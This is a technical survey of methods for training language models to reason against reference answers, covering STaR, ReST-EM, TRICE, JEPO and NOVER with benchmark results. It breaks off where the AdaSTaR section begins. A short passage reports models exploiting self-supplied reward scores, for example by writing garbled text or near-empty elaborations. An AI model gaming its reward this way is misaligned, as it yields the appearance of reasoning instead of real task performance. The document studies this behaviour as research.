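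**VeriFree** avoids vanishing probabilities by using only questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate verifier model. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the comparison with the other samples lowered final accuracy by more than 3 points.

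**RLPR** has no such limit on length, and its tests show why averaging is necessary. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean token probability with the probability of the whole answer, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. VeriFree, which also uses whole-answer probability, reached 47.6% when they ran it on the same base model with VeriFree's own short-answer data, so long answers probably caused most of the drop.

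Subtracting the no-elaboration baseline had a much smaller effect in RLPR. It added 2.7 points on TheoremQA, or about 20 of the 747 questions, and 2.4 on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. Liu and colleagues left this step out of NOVER because GRPO makes it redundant. Subtracting the baseline from the score of every elaboration of a problem lowers the group's average by the same amount, so the difference between each score and the average doesn't change.

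Both findings can be true because RLPR also clips negative scores to zero, so every elaboration that lowers the answer's probability gets the same score, however large the drop. Clipping therefore changes the differences between scores within a group, which subtraction alone does not do. If RLPR also compares rewards within each group, its improvement must come from clipping.

Liu and colleagues' **NOVER** uses perplexity, which is exp(−(ln P)/L). A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts the answer with certainty, and higher values are worse. NOVER divides the exponent by 1 + ln(length of the elaboration), which favors longer elaborations when P is the same. An additional reward favors shorter elaborations by counting how many other samples are both longer and higher in perplexity.

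They then convert perplexity to ranks, because improvements varied so much between problems that training became unstable. On tasks with objectively correct answers, only the best elaboration of each problem gets a reward. C and D would earn as much as A, since each ranks first for its problem.

A model that supplies its own scores can learn to exploit their flaws. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that this risk grows as feedback depends less on independent evidence. Models trained with early versions of NOVER wrote either overlong, garbled text ("reasoning explosion") or almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question ("reasoning collapse"). Three changes together made training stable: the brevity reward, a rule that badly formatted responses receive no reward, and a scoring copy of the model that gradually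 follows the one in training.

**JEPO** aims at the marginal likelihood, the probability of the reference answer averaged over all the elaborations the model might write. For n elaborations, it estimates the logarithm of that quantity as

ln[(P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n]

The result depends on whether we average before or after taking logarithms. If two elaborations have P values of 0.9 and 0.001, their mean is 0.45. Averaging the logarithms first and then converting back gives only 0.03, because the low value dominates. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, and the gap tends to shrink as n grows. Plain log-probability training therefore puts more pressure on the model to avoid occasional bad elaborations, while JEPO penalizes them little if others succeed.

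Tang and colleagues tested JEPO with four elaborations per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems. On held-out problems, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers, and better than the version that averages the logarithms. On proofs, where no such program was available, a model trained with JEPO assigned higher likelihoods to the reference proofs than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

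JEPO's second component trains the model to give the reference answer after each elaboration. Zhou and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of JEPO, object that this weakens the link between the model's reasoning and its answers. For example, if an elaboration concludes that there are 7 apples when the right answer is 6, the model is still trained to answer 6. VeriFree has a similar component but multiplies it by P, so a bad elaboration has little influence.

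This objection applies less to the current version of JEPO. It puts several elaborations inside the logarithm, so each one influences this component in proportion to its share of the total P, and a flawed elaboration has little influence if the group contains a good one. Tang and colleagues also gave the component a weight of no more than 0.01 on short answers, though they used about 1 on long ones.

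### The scores side by side

These four projects used different models and data, so their results are hard to compare. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared the main scores under the same conditions in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two instruction-following models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers that a program can check. Alpaca (general instructions and responses) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) have mostly long answers and about 50,000 examples each.

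Every reward except JEPO's used the gain over the mean of the other samples. For short answers, the model wrote 32 elaborations per problem. For each combination, the table shows accuracy when the model always picks its most probable next token ("greedy"), accuracy when it samples at temperature 1, and perplexity.

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
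| Untrained model | 17.1 / 10.8 / 67.3 | 21.2 / 16.6 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 5.2 / 137.3 | 14.0 / 11.0 / 13.1 |
| Correctness | 42.7 / 41.4 / 13.9 | 55.9 / 55.4 / 8.3 | 28.6 / 28.5 / 16.9 | 38.3 / 38.6 / 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 / 7.1 | 56.5 / 53.3 / 5.9 | 31.8 / 28.5 / 10.3 | 38.7 / 36.8 / 15.3 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 / 3.0 | 57.4 / 47.3 / 2.0 | 30.8 / 21.7 / 3.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 / 2.3 |
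| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 / 2.2 | 56.8 / 44.2 / 1.6 | 32.4 / 18.0 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 25.8 / 1.8 |
| Mean token log-probability | 43.7 / 34.8 / 2.3 | 56.1 / 42.5 / 1.6 | 32.2 / 18.3 / 2.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 / 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 14.4 / 10.0 / 2.6 | 18.3 / 12.0 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 6.5 / 2.1 |

The rewards lead to nearly the same greedy accuracy. The probability-based scores mostly do slightly better than the correctness reward, but each figure averages only two runs, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

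With sampling, log-probability training scores about 7 to 13 points below correctness training, while plain probability training stays within about 2 points of correctness training. The order reverses for perplexity, where log-probability training does best and correctness training does worst.

Both patterns follow from the shape of the logarithm. A reward based on P is nearly the same whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001. The log-probabilities are −4.6 and −9.2, so training on log-probability strongly discourages confident errors, and the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Greedy decoding ignores those alternatives, but random sampling sometimes picks one.

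The perplexities in the table are computed with one elaboration at a time. Averaging P over 32 elaborations before computing perplexity comes closer to the marginal likelihood and narrows the gap between the two rewards. For Llama on MATH, perplexity falls from 7.1 to about 3.7 with the probability reward and from 2.2 to about 2.0 with the log-probability reward.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO only with groups of four, because its reward is harder to calculate efficiently for larger groups. They found no strong difference in greedy accuracy between JEPO and plain log-probability, and concluded that the extra complexity was not worthwhile. When the model samples its answers, however, JEPO scores 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than plain log-probability in all four combinations in their results.

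A later comparison supports the finding on greedy accuracy and extends it to other subjects. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on about 21,000 general and mathematical questions, once with a correctness reward and once with log-probability. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the model averaged 31.48% with the correctness reward and 31.49% with log-probability. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, log-probability scored higher on every one, averaging 36.37% against 34.56%. Piao and Park used only greedy decoding, so they did not test for the weakness under sampling.

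GeneralThinker is a method for giving credit to individual tokens. It compares each token's probability when the model can see the reference answer with its probability under the original model, which can't see the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better than the rest of the elaboration get more credit. The average score rose to 33.97% on mathematics and science and to 37.04% on general knowledge. More than half of the 2.48-point improvement in mathematics and science comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where the difference is four problems out of 40.

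Without limits on the size and direction of these adjustments, training became unstable and the general-knowledge average fell to 34.31%. Piao and Park acknowledge that wording, formatting or phrases that give the answer away may affect the token scores. GeneralThinker is a promising refinement of log-probability rewards, but it does not change the basic comparison between scores.

### Shrinking elaborations

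On long answers, the choice of score made a much larger difference. The table gives the perplexity of the reference answer and the average length of the elaboration in tokens. The length includes about five tokens of formatting, so a length of 5 means there is no elaboration.

| Reward | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
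| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| Mean token log-probability | 3.06 / 9 | 2.78 / 9 | 2.57 / 14 | 2.44 / 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

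The models learned nothing about proofs when the reward was plain probability, because P was too close to zero to provide a signal. Log-probability rewards improved perplexity, but only to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, and the elaborations almost disappeared. On NuminaProof, they shrank from hundreds of tokens to about ten. The models had effectively learned to skip the reasoning and write the answer.

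Perplexity is also a narrow measure because it only shows how well a model predicts one particular proof or response. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test whether the models' own proofs were valid.

To find out why the elaborations shrank, they had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 elaborations for each of 100 problems. On both NuminaProof and MATH, longer elaborations of the same problem tended to go with lower log-probabilities for the reference answer. Training compares elaborations of the same problem, so scoring by log-probability rewards shorter ones from the start, even though the correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive when all the NuminaProof problems were pooled. On MATH, elaborations also became shorter early in log-probability training, but later recovered to about 300 tokens or more. With plain probability as the score, the correlation within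 MATH problems was slightly positive, and the elaborations did not shrink.

The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after one of its own elaborations, so the typical gain over the no-elaboration baseline was negative. Comparing elaborations only with each other hides this, because a nearly empty one does less harm than the rest and earns a positive reward. Clipping the gain at zero, as in RLPR, would give the harmful elaborations and the nearly empty one almost the same score, which might remove the incentive to shorten them. The mean token probability reward in this experiment left out RLPR's subtraction and clipping, so its collapse doesn't show whether they would prevent the shortening.

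Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Staying close to the original model.** A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the untrained model kept the elaborations longer, but the log-probability of the reference answers fell.
- **Penalizing short elaborations.** They subtracted a fixed amount for every token below a minimum length, which they set at 100, 150, 300 or 500. This had the same drawback.
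- **A warm start.** They first trained the model to predict reference answers after elaborations it had already written, without training it on the elaborations themselves. Lengths then settled at 100 to 200 tokens during reinforcement learning, but perplexity only matched ordinary fine-tuning.

JEPO eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning on long answers when Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The collapse may therefore partly reflect too little computation.

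Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why elaborations failed to help. One is that a single reward gives less information about each token when an elaboration is long, so useful long elaborations take more time to learn than short ones. That fits the recovery on MATH, but it does not explain why only the log-probability scores caused a dip there. It also suggests that the penalty on short elaborations should have helped.

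The other is that the model has room to do the necessary computation internally while writing a long answer, but not while writing one of a few tokens. A proof also spells out many of its own steps, so an elaboration has less to add. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest testing this idea on datasets whose answers range from short to long, to see whether elaborations stop helping at a particular length.

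## Choosing what to keep and retraining in rounds

After scoring the elaborations, developers still have to choose which ones to train on, which model to train, and when to stop. Betz and colleagues left most of these choices open. In 2022, STaR specified all three with a short procedure that later methods mostly adjust.

### The STaR algorithm

STaR takes a pretrained model M, a dataset of problems with reference answers, and a few worked examples. Zelikman and colleagues call the model after n rounds Mₙ, with M₀ as the original. Round n goes as follows:

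1. Mₙ₋₁ writes one elaboration and one answer for every problem.
2. Mₙ₋₁ writes another elaboration and answer with the reference answer as a hint. Only the problems it failed need this step.
3. If the unaided answer is right, its elaboration goes into the training set.
4. If the unaided answer is wrong but the hinted one is right, the hinted elaboration goes in, without the hint.
5. Fine-tuning M on this set produces Mₙ.

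In the last line, fine-tuning starts from the original model M, not from Mₙ₋₁, which is used only to generate the next training set. Zelikman and colleagues restart from M to avoid overfitting. Each round also builds a new training set, so a problem that the model solves in one round but misses in the next drops out unless the model solves it with a hint.

In the first step, the model always picks its most probable next token, so it produces one reasoning trace per problem and there is nothing to rank. Every trace that passes the correctness filter counts equally.

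Training lasts 40 steps in the first round and 20% longer in each later round than in the one before, because a slow start led to better models in the end. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training reached 7,912 steps in the 30th round, and Zelikman and colleagues capped the length there. For addition with hints, they started with 300 steps and added 20 per round. Without hints, starting with 300 steps made the model overfit to one-digit sums, presumably because its early training data contained little else.

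They stopped when accuracy leveled off and reported the best round, which probably flatters the results slightly.

### ReST-EM's choices

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the same basic procedure to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They called their method ReST-EM and trained the models on MATH and on APPS, a set of programming problems whose solutions are checked with test cases.

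| Choice | STaR | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborations per problem | One, always taking the likeliest token | 32 for MATH and 64 for APPS, at temperature 0.7 |
| What to keep | The elaboration, if correct | Correct elaborations, up to 10 per problem |
| Hints | For failed problems | None |
| Earlier training data | Replaced | Replaced |
| Fine-tuning starts from | The original model | The original model |
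| Training per round | 40 steps, then 20% more each round | Until results on validation problems stop improving |
| Number of rounds | Until accuracy levels off | A few |

Singh and colleagues dropped hints because, in early trials, hints produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. They added the cap because repeated sampling overrepresents easy problems. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, 32 attempts at each give about 29 correct solutions to the easy problem and one or two to the hard one, and the cap keeps only 10 of the 29.

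They also compared restarting with an earlier method, ReST, which keeps training the latest model. The two approaches did about equally well on APPS, but restarting gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. Continued training apparently reduces general ability somewhat without improving performance on the target task.

Another experiment compared several rounds with a single large one. One round with three times as many solutions per problem brought the largest model to 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The small advantage of multiple rounds is expected, since later rounds sample from a better model. On APPS, however, the second round made results worse.

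Neither method accumulates data, although Betz and colleagues proposed adding the best new elaborations to the existing set. Accumulating data would keep solutions to problems that the latest model misses, but it would also keep the output of the earliest and weakest model.

### Selecting by a graded score

STaR and ReST-EM use a pass/fail filter, so they can keep every trace that passes. Ranking elaborations by gain requires deciding whether to compare them within each problem or across the whole dataset.

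In the earlier example with elaborations A to D, ranking by probability gain across the dataset selected two elaborations for the same problem. Keeping the best one for each problem selects A, C and D instead. This covers all three problems but includes D, whose probability gain is tiny. A reasonable compromise is to keep at most one elaboration per problem and require a minimum gain. A minimum of 0.05 would keep A and C.

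Whether a stricter threshold helps depends on how the answers are scored. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models judge their own answers without seeing reference answers. When a model wrote out a justification and a grade from 1 to 10, filtering helped more as the threshold rose. When the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", filtering helped most at an intermediate threshold. As developers raise the threshold on a noisy score, errors in the score play a larger part in determining which answers pass.

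### The ideal weight of an elaboration

Probability theory offers a less arbitrary answer. Treat the elaboration as a hidden step between problem and answer. The marginal likelihood is then a sum over every elaboration the model might write:

p(a | c) = Σₑ p(e | c) × p(a | c, e)

The first factor is the elaboration's prior probability, meaning how often the model writes it when it sees only the problem.

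Suppose training aims to raise ln p(a | c). The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to move the parameters. The gradient of the logarithm of a sum is the gradient of the sum divided by the sum, and the gradient of each term is the term times the gradient of its own logarithm. This gives

∇ ln p(a | c) = Σₑ w(e) × ∇ ln p(e, a | c)

w(e) = p(e | c) × [p(a | c, e) / p(a | c)]

Fine-tuning on the elaboration and answer moves the model in the direction ∇ ln p(e, a | c). The best way to raise the marginal likelihood is therefore to fine-tune on every elaboration, each with a weight w(e). This weight is the elaboration's prior probability times the ratio of the answer's probability given that elaboration to its average probability across elaborations. By Bayes' rule, w(e) equals p(e | c, a), the distribution that a hint approximates.

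The average here covers the model's own elaborations, so it differs from the no-elaboration baseline. As before, the choice of baseline matters only across problems. Dividing by p(a | c) makes the weights for each problem sum to one, so hard problems count as much as easy ones.

Developers do not have to calculate the prior, because sampling already accounts for it. A model writes likely elaborations often and unlikely ones rarely, so a sampled elaboration needs only the ratio as its weight. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers may not have to calculate the ratio either. A sampled answer is right with probability p(a | c, e), so a correctness filter accepts each elaboration with that probability, and the accepted elaborations follow the ideal distribution.

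This justifies the crude filter better than one might expect, but only if the model samples from its unmodified distribution. STaR picks the most likely token at each step and ReST-EM samples at a temperature of 0.7, so neither meets that condition.

### Why repeating the round helps

The ideal weights depend on the model, so they change as the model trains. Expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for problems with hidden variables, handles this by alternating two steps. The expectation step finds the weights for the current model, and the maximization step then holds those weights fixed and fits the model to the weighted elaborations. Generating and filtering approximate the first step, and fine-tuning approximates the second.

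For any distribution q over elaborations, Jensen's inequality gives

ln p(a | c) ≥ Σₑ q(e) × ln[p(e, a | c) / q(e)]

The expectation step sets q to the ideal distribution w, which makes the two sides equal. The maximization step then raises the right side. Because the left side is never lower than the right, the likelihood of the reference answers cannot fall from one round to the next.

That guarantee applies only to exact steps on the training problems. A real round uses a finite sample and stops fine-tuning early, and the inequality implies nothing about new problems. Restarting matters because fine-tuning stops early. If each maximization step reached the best possible fit, the starting point would make no difference.

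### Two elaborations, worked through

Suppose a model can write only two elaborations of a problem. A sound one has a prior probability of 0.1 and leads to the right answer with probability 0.9. A weak one has a prior of 0.9 and leads to the right answer with probability 0.2. The model's accuracy is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

The sound elaboration's ideal weight is 0.09 / 0.27, or one third. If fine-tuning matches the weights exactly and leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, the model writes the sound elaboration a third of the time in the next round, and accuracy rises to 0.43.

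| Exact rounds completed | Share of sound elaborations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Each round multiplies the odds of the sound elaboration by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. After n rounds, an elaboration's probability is proportional to its prior probability times p(a | c, e)ⁿ, and accuracy approaches 0.9.

In this example, keeping only the best elaboration reaches 0.9 in a single round and discards the alternative, but this works only if the model has written the sound elaboration. Four samples include it just 34% of the time. If all four are weak, training on the best of them alone could eliminate the sound elaboration for good. A mistake in scoring would have the same effect. Exact rounds take longer but keep some probability on both elaborations.

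STaR would do badly here without a hint. The model's most likely text is the weak elaboration, which gives the right answer a probability of only 0.2. The most likely answer is therefore probably wrong, and if so, the problem adds nothing to the training set.

Keeping the answer probabilities fixed is an important simplification. Actual fine-tuning usually trains on the answer's tokens too, so it can also raise the 0.2. In the extreme case, the model could memorize the answer and give it after either elaboration, which would bring accuracy on this problem to 1 without improving the reasoning.

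Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, argue for keeping alternatives because reinforcement learning that only maximizes reward tends to settle on a few outputs. In a simple demonstration, they asked GPT-J for random whole numbers up to 100 and rewarded every valid one equally. The model learned to give valid numbers, but their distribution stayed heavily skewed because the reward didn't favor rare numbers over common ones.

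Hu and colleagues trained a language model with generative flow networks, a technique that makes the probability of each output proportional to its reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs and an even distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. With p(e, a | c) as the reward, the technique teaches a model to write elaborations in proportion to their ideal weights. On whole-number arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, they report a 63% improvement over both ordinary fine-tuning and reward maximization.

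### The loop as a filtered policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues derived STaR from reinforcement learning instead. Give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward on a problem is then p(a | c), and its gradient is

∇ p(a | c) = E[ 1(â = a) × ∇ ln p(e, â | c) ]

where E is the average over the model's own samples, â is the sampled answer, and 1(â = a) is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. The zeros remove every failed attempt, which is just what the correctness filter does.

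STaR approximates this gradient in two ways. It uses the most likely text instead of random samples, which reduces random variation but biases the search. It also takes many training steps on one batch of text, although the formula strictly applies only to the model that wrote the text. ReST-EM deliberately makes the second approximation too, because online reinforcement learning has to sample from each new version of the model, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Working in rounds can separate generation from training.

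Because ∇p = p × ∇ ln p, maximizing expected reward gives each problem the same gradient as expectation-maximization, multiplied by p, the model's current chance of solving it. This weight is 500 times as large for a problem the model solves half the time as for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) argues that this is why STaR tends to give up on hard problems. In STaR, each problem contributes either one reasoning trace or none. ReST-EM partly corrects the imbalance by keeping at most 10 of 32 sampled solutions per problem, so all problems that the model solves more than about a third of the time count roughly equally.

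### TRICE

Phan and colleagues designed TRICE to sample from the ideal distribution. It stores one elaboration per problem. At each training step, the model writes a new elaboration for every problem in a small batch, which replaces the stored one only if it leads to the right answer. The model then trains on the stored elaborations that are correct.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws from a difficult distribution by making random replacements under a suitable acceptance rule. With graded answer probabilities, the new elaboration replaces the old one with probability

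min(1, p(a | c, e_new) / p(a | c, e_old))

In the two-elaboration example, the sound elaboration, when proposed, always replaces the weak one, while the weak one replaces the sound one 22% of the time. But the model proposes the weak one nine times as often, so in the long run the memory holds the sound elaboration a third of the time, which is its ideal weight.

A correct proposal takes 1/p(a | c) attempts on average, so stored solutions to hard problems can go out of date as the model changes. The memory is still a useful compromise between replacing and accumulating data, because it keeps every solved problem while replacing old solutions with newer ones.

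TRICE also uses failed attempts to make the gradient estimate less noisy. If training raised the probability of everything the model writes, in proportion to how often it writes it, the changes would cancel out, so TRICE can subtract a multiple β of the gradient for each fresh elaboration without changing the average result. It sets β to the model's accuracy, estimated from the other problems in the batch.

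Suppose accuracy is 90%. When a fresh elaboration is right, training raises its probability with a weight of only 0.1. When it is wrong, training raises the probability of the stored elaboration with full weight and lowers that of the failed one with a weight of 0.9. Most updates are therefore small, and the noise approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%. At low accuracy, β is close to zero, and failed elaborations barely affect TRICE's updates. Phan and colleagues show that estimates based only on failures become extremely noisy when most attempts fail.

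TRICE was tested on a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, training only a set of adjustable vectors placed before the prompt. Using failures raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 72.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, and from 72.8% to 74.7% on GSM8K.

TRICE's more exact sampler is not always worth its complexity. Plain rejection sampling, with four attempts per problem and a correctness filter, reached only 64.6% on BIG-Bench Hard but 77.9% on GSM8K. Its GSM8K score was better than TRICE's when TRICE started from examples the model had written, and about matched the 77.7% TRICE reached when it started from examples in the dataset.

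TRICE's clearest advantage over STaR is that it uses more of the training set. By the end of training, it had found a correct elaboration for 98.8% of the GSM8K training problems, compared with STaR's 80.2%. Phan and colleagues attribute STaR's lower coverage to memorization. On every BIG-Bench Hard task, STaR's final training loss implied that the model gave each whole elaboration in its training set a probability of about 94% or more, so the next round would produce nearly the same texts. Restarting from the original model does not prevent this, because that model is then trained on the texts from the previous round.

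Phan and colleagues also tried a separate "guide" that was given the answer. They weighted each elaboration by how likely the model was to write it without the answer, compared with how likely the guide was to write it. Each extra token usually lowered the weight slightly, so training favored short elaborations and sometimes shrank them to nothing. Careful tuning could prevent this, but the guide then imitated the model's usual reasoning and added the right answer at the end.

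### Dividing the sampling budget

Drawing the same number of samples for every problem makes some estimates noisier than others, even when all problems have equal weight in training. An estimate from one correct elaboration is much noisier than an estimate from 29. Yao and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of samples among the problems to minimize the total noise.

Let pᵢ be the share of attempts at problem i that succeed, Gᵢ the typical size of the gradient from a correct attempt, and nᵢ the number of attempts. The noise from problem i is at most Gᵢ² / (pᵢnᵢ). Minimizing the sum for a fixed total gives

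nᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / √pᵢ

If two problems have gradients of the same size but success rates of 64% and 4%, the harder one should get four times as many attempts. The easier one still produces four times as many correct elaborations, but it would produce 16 times as many if both got the same number of attempts.

Applied exactly, this rule would allocate most of the budget to problems the model can't solve and problems whose reference answers are wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore replace pᵢ under the square root with pᵢ + α/pᵢᵏ, where α and k are positive constants. The added term becomes very large as pᵢ approaches zero, which cuts the budget for problems the model almost never solves. They estimate pᵢ and Gᵢ from a pilot batch of samples and reallocate the budget every 10 training steps.

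Adding the method, called GVM, to a version of reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which trains on the highest-scoring samples for each problem, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6%. Adding it to GRPO raised the average from 38.1% to 40.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model's final averages barely changed. RAFT scored 49.1% with and without GVM, while GRPO scored 49.9% with it and 49.1% without it. GVM made RAFT training two to four times faster for the smaller model, measured in training updates, but this leaves out the computation spent on the pilot samples.

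If the model never solves a problem, dividing the budget differently does not help. The filtered gradient for that problem is exactly zero, and GVM assigns the problem no further samples. This can affect a large share of problems. Without hints, STaR's final training set covered 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA training problems and only 25.0% of those in GSM8K. Hints raised coverage to 86.7% and 28.7%. Even with 32 attempts per problem, ReST-EM found correct solutions for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems.

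Selection by predictive gain, which Betz and colleagues suggested, can rank elaborations of a problem even if every sampled answer is wrong, because the reference answer still has some probability. The drawback is that it can also select texts like elaboration D.

### Sharpening

A model that trains on its own output, with no outside feedback, cannot gain information it did not already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how it might improve anyway. Judging a response is often easier than finding a good one, so a model may rate some responses highly yet rarely produce them. Training can make these responses common, a process the researchers call sharpening.

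Their mathematical results concern a loop without reference answers. The model samples N responses to each problem, keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability, and trains on it. The aim is a model that nearly always gives its own most probable response, y*. How hard this is depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = average over problems of 1 / p(y* | c)

If y* has a probability of 0.5 on half the problems and 0.001 on the other half, C is (2 + 1,000) / 2, or 501, and almost all of that comes from the problems where y* is unlikely.

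Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and evaluates their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε², where ε is the share of problems on which it may fail. Fine-tuning on the best of N responses comes close to this minimum.

Adapting the number of samples to each problem reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage, provided the set of possible models has enough structure for what it learns from some responses to apply to others.

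STaR and its relatives have reference answers, which make a substantial difference. In the two-elaboration example, the model's most probable complete response contains the weak elaboration. The weak elaboration with the right answer has a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.09 for the sound one. Sharpening by the model's own probabilities would therefore entrench the weak elaboration, while the reference answer shifts training toward the sound one. Coverage still matters, because a correctness filter can only select good samples that the model has already written.

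Song and colleagues measured how much models could gain from checking their own work. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's responses after filtering or reweighting by its own judgments, minus the accuracy of all its responses. The reweighting has the same form as the ideal weight, with the model's judgment in place of the reference answer. A model trained on the filtered or reweighted responses improves by at least this gap, minus any of the gain that training fails to reproduce. The gap can be positive only if the responses vary in quality and the model's judgments track that quality.

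They sampled 128 responses per problem from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly all checking methods, even though they solved some problems. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size tested, as one would expect if recognizing a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On four-by-four sudoku, only the largest models benefited, but their gains were large. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own checks added 17 percentage points.

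Repeating the process soon stopped helping. For Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. As a model learns to write output that passes its own checks, those checks reject less of it. Reference answers do not become less useful as a filter in this way, which may help explain why Zelikman and colleagues could run STaR for 16 rounds on addition and 36 on GSM8K.

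In the two smaller models, accuracy rose by more than the gap after the first round. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning, through fine-tuning, to format their answers as the benchmark required.

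## Results on question-answering benchmarks

A model's score can rise after retraining even if its reasoning has not improved. It may have learned the expected answer format, as two of the models Song and colleagues tested did, or benefited from task practice that any other training would also have given it.

A fair test uses problems the model has not trained on and compares the model with a copy fine-tuned on the answers alone. Both copies should get the same amount of computation, including the computation spent on writing reasoning traces. The results should cover every round, because choosing the best round by its test score overstates the method's performance. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions, and most do not give both copies equal computation.

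### STaR with GPT-J

The first results are from 2022, when Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the share of training problems that contributed to the final training set.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for an answer | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompting with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 (100%) | 5.8 (100%) |
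| STaR without hints | 68.8 (69.7%) | 10.1 (25.0%) |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 (86.7%) | 10.7 (28.7%) |

STaR beat fine-tuning on answers alone by 12.5 points on CommonsenseQA, although it trained on fewer of the training problems. Hints account for 3.7 of those points. On GSM8K, they account for 0.6 of the 4.9-point gain, or about eight of the 1,319 test problems. The GSM8K version with hints also trained for ten more rounds. Only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems were added to the final training set through a hint, compared with 8.5% for CommonsenseQA.

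Hints helped more when Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of fine-tuning. In that setting, hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 60.9% to 69.9%, so hints and worked examples seem to help in some of the same ways.

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger than the model trained with STaR, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. It answered about six more of the 1,221 questions correctly than the STaR model did. But Zelikman and colleagues reported the score from STaR's best round, and they measured it on the development set because the answers to the official test set are not public.

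On addition, STaR with hints reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. The comparison favors STaR, which trained for about 7,200 steps over 16 rounds and drew on a pool of 50,000 sums, while the answers-only model trained for 5,000 steps on 10,000 sums. STaR also had to write out its working for 10,000 sums in every round.

In a further experiment, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training from about the 20th round. The model then solved many sums with nine and ten digits, which is harder to attribute to extra practice because it had trained only on shorter ones.

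### The same test on newer models

In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and recorded how much computation each method used. They used Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, for five of the six datasets below. For GSM8K they used Qwen 2.5 3B, because no version of STaR improved the Llama model there.

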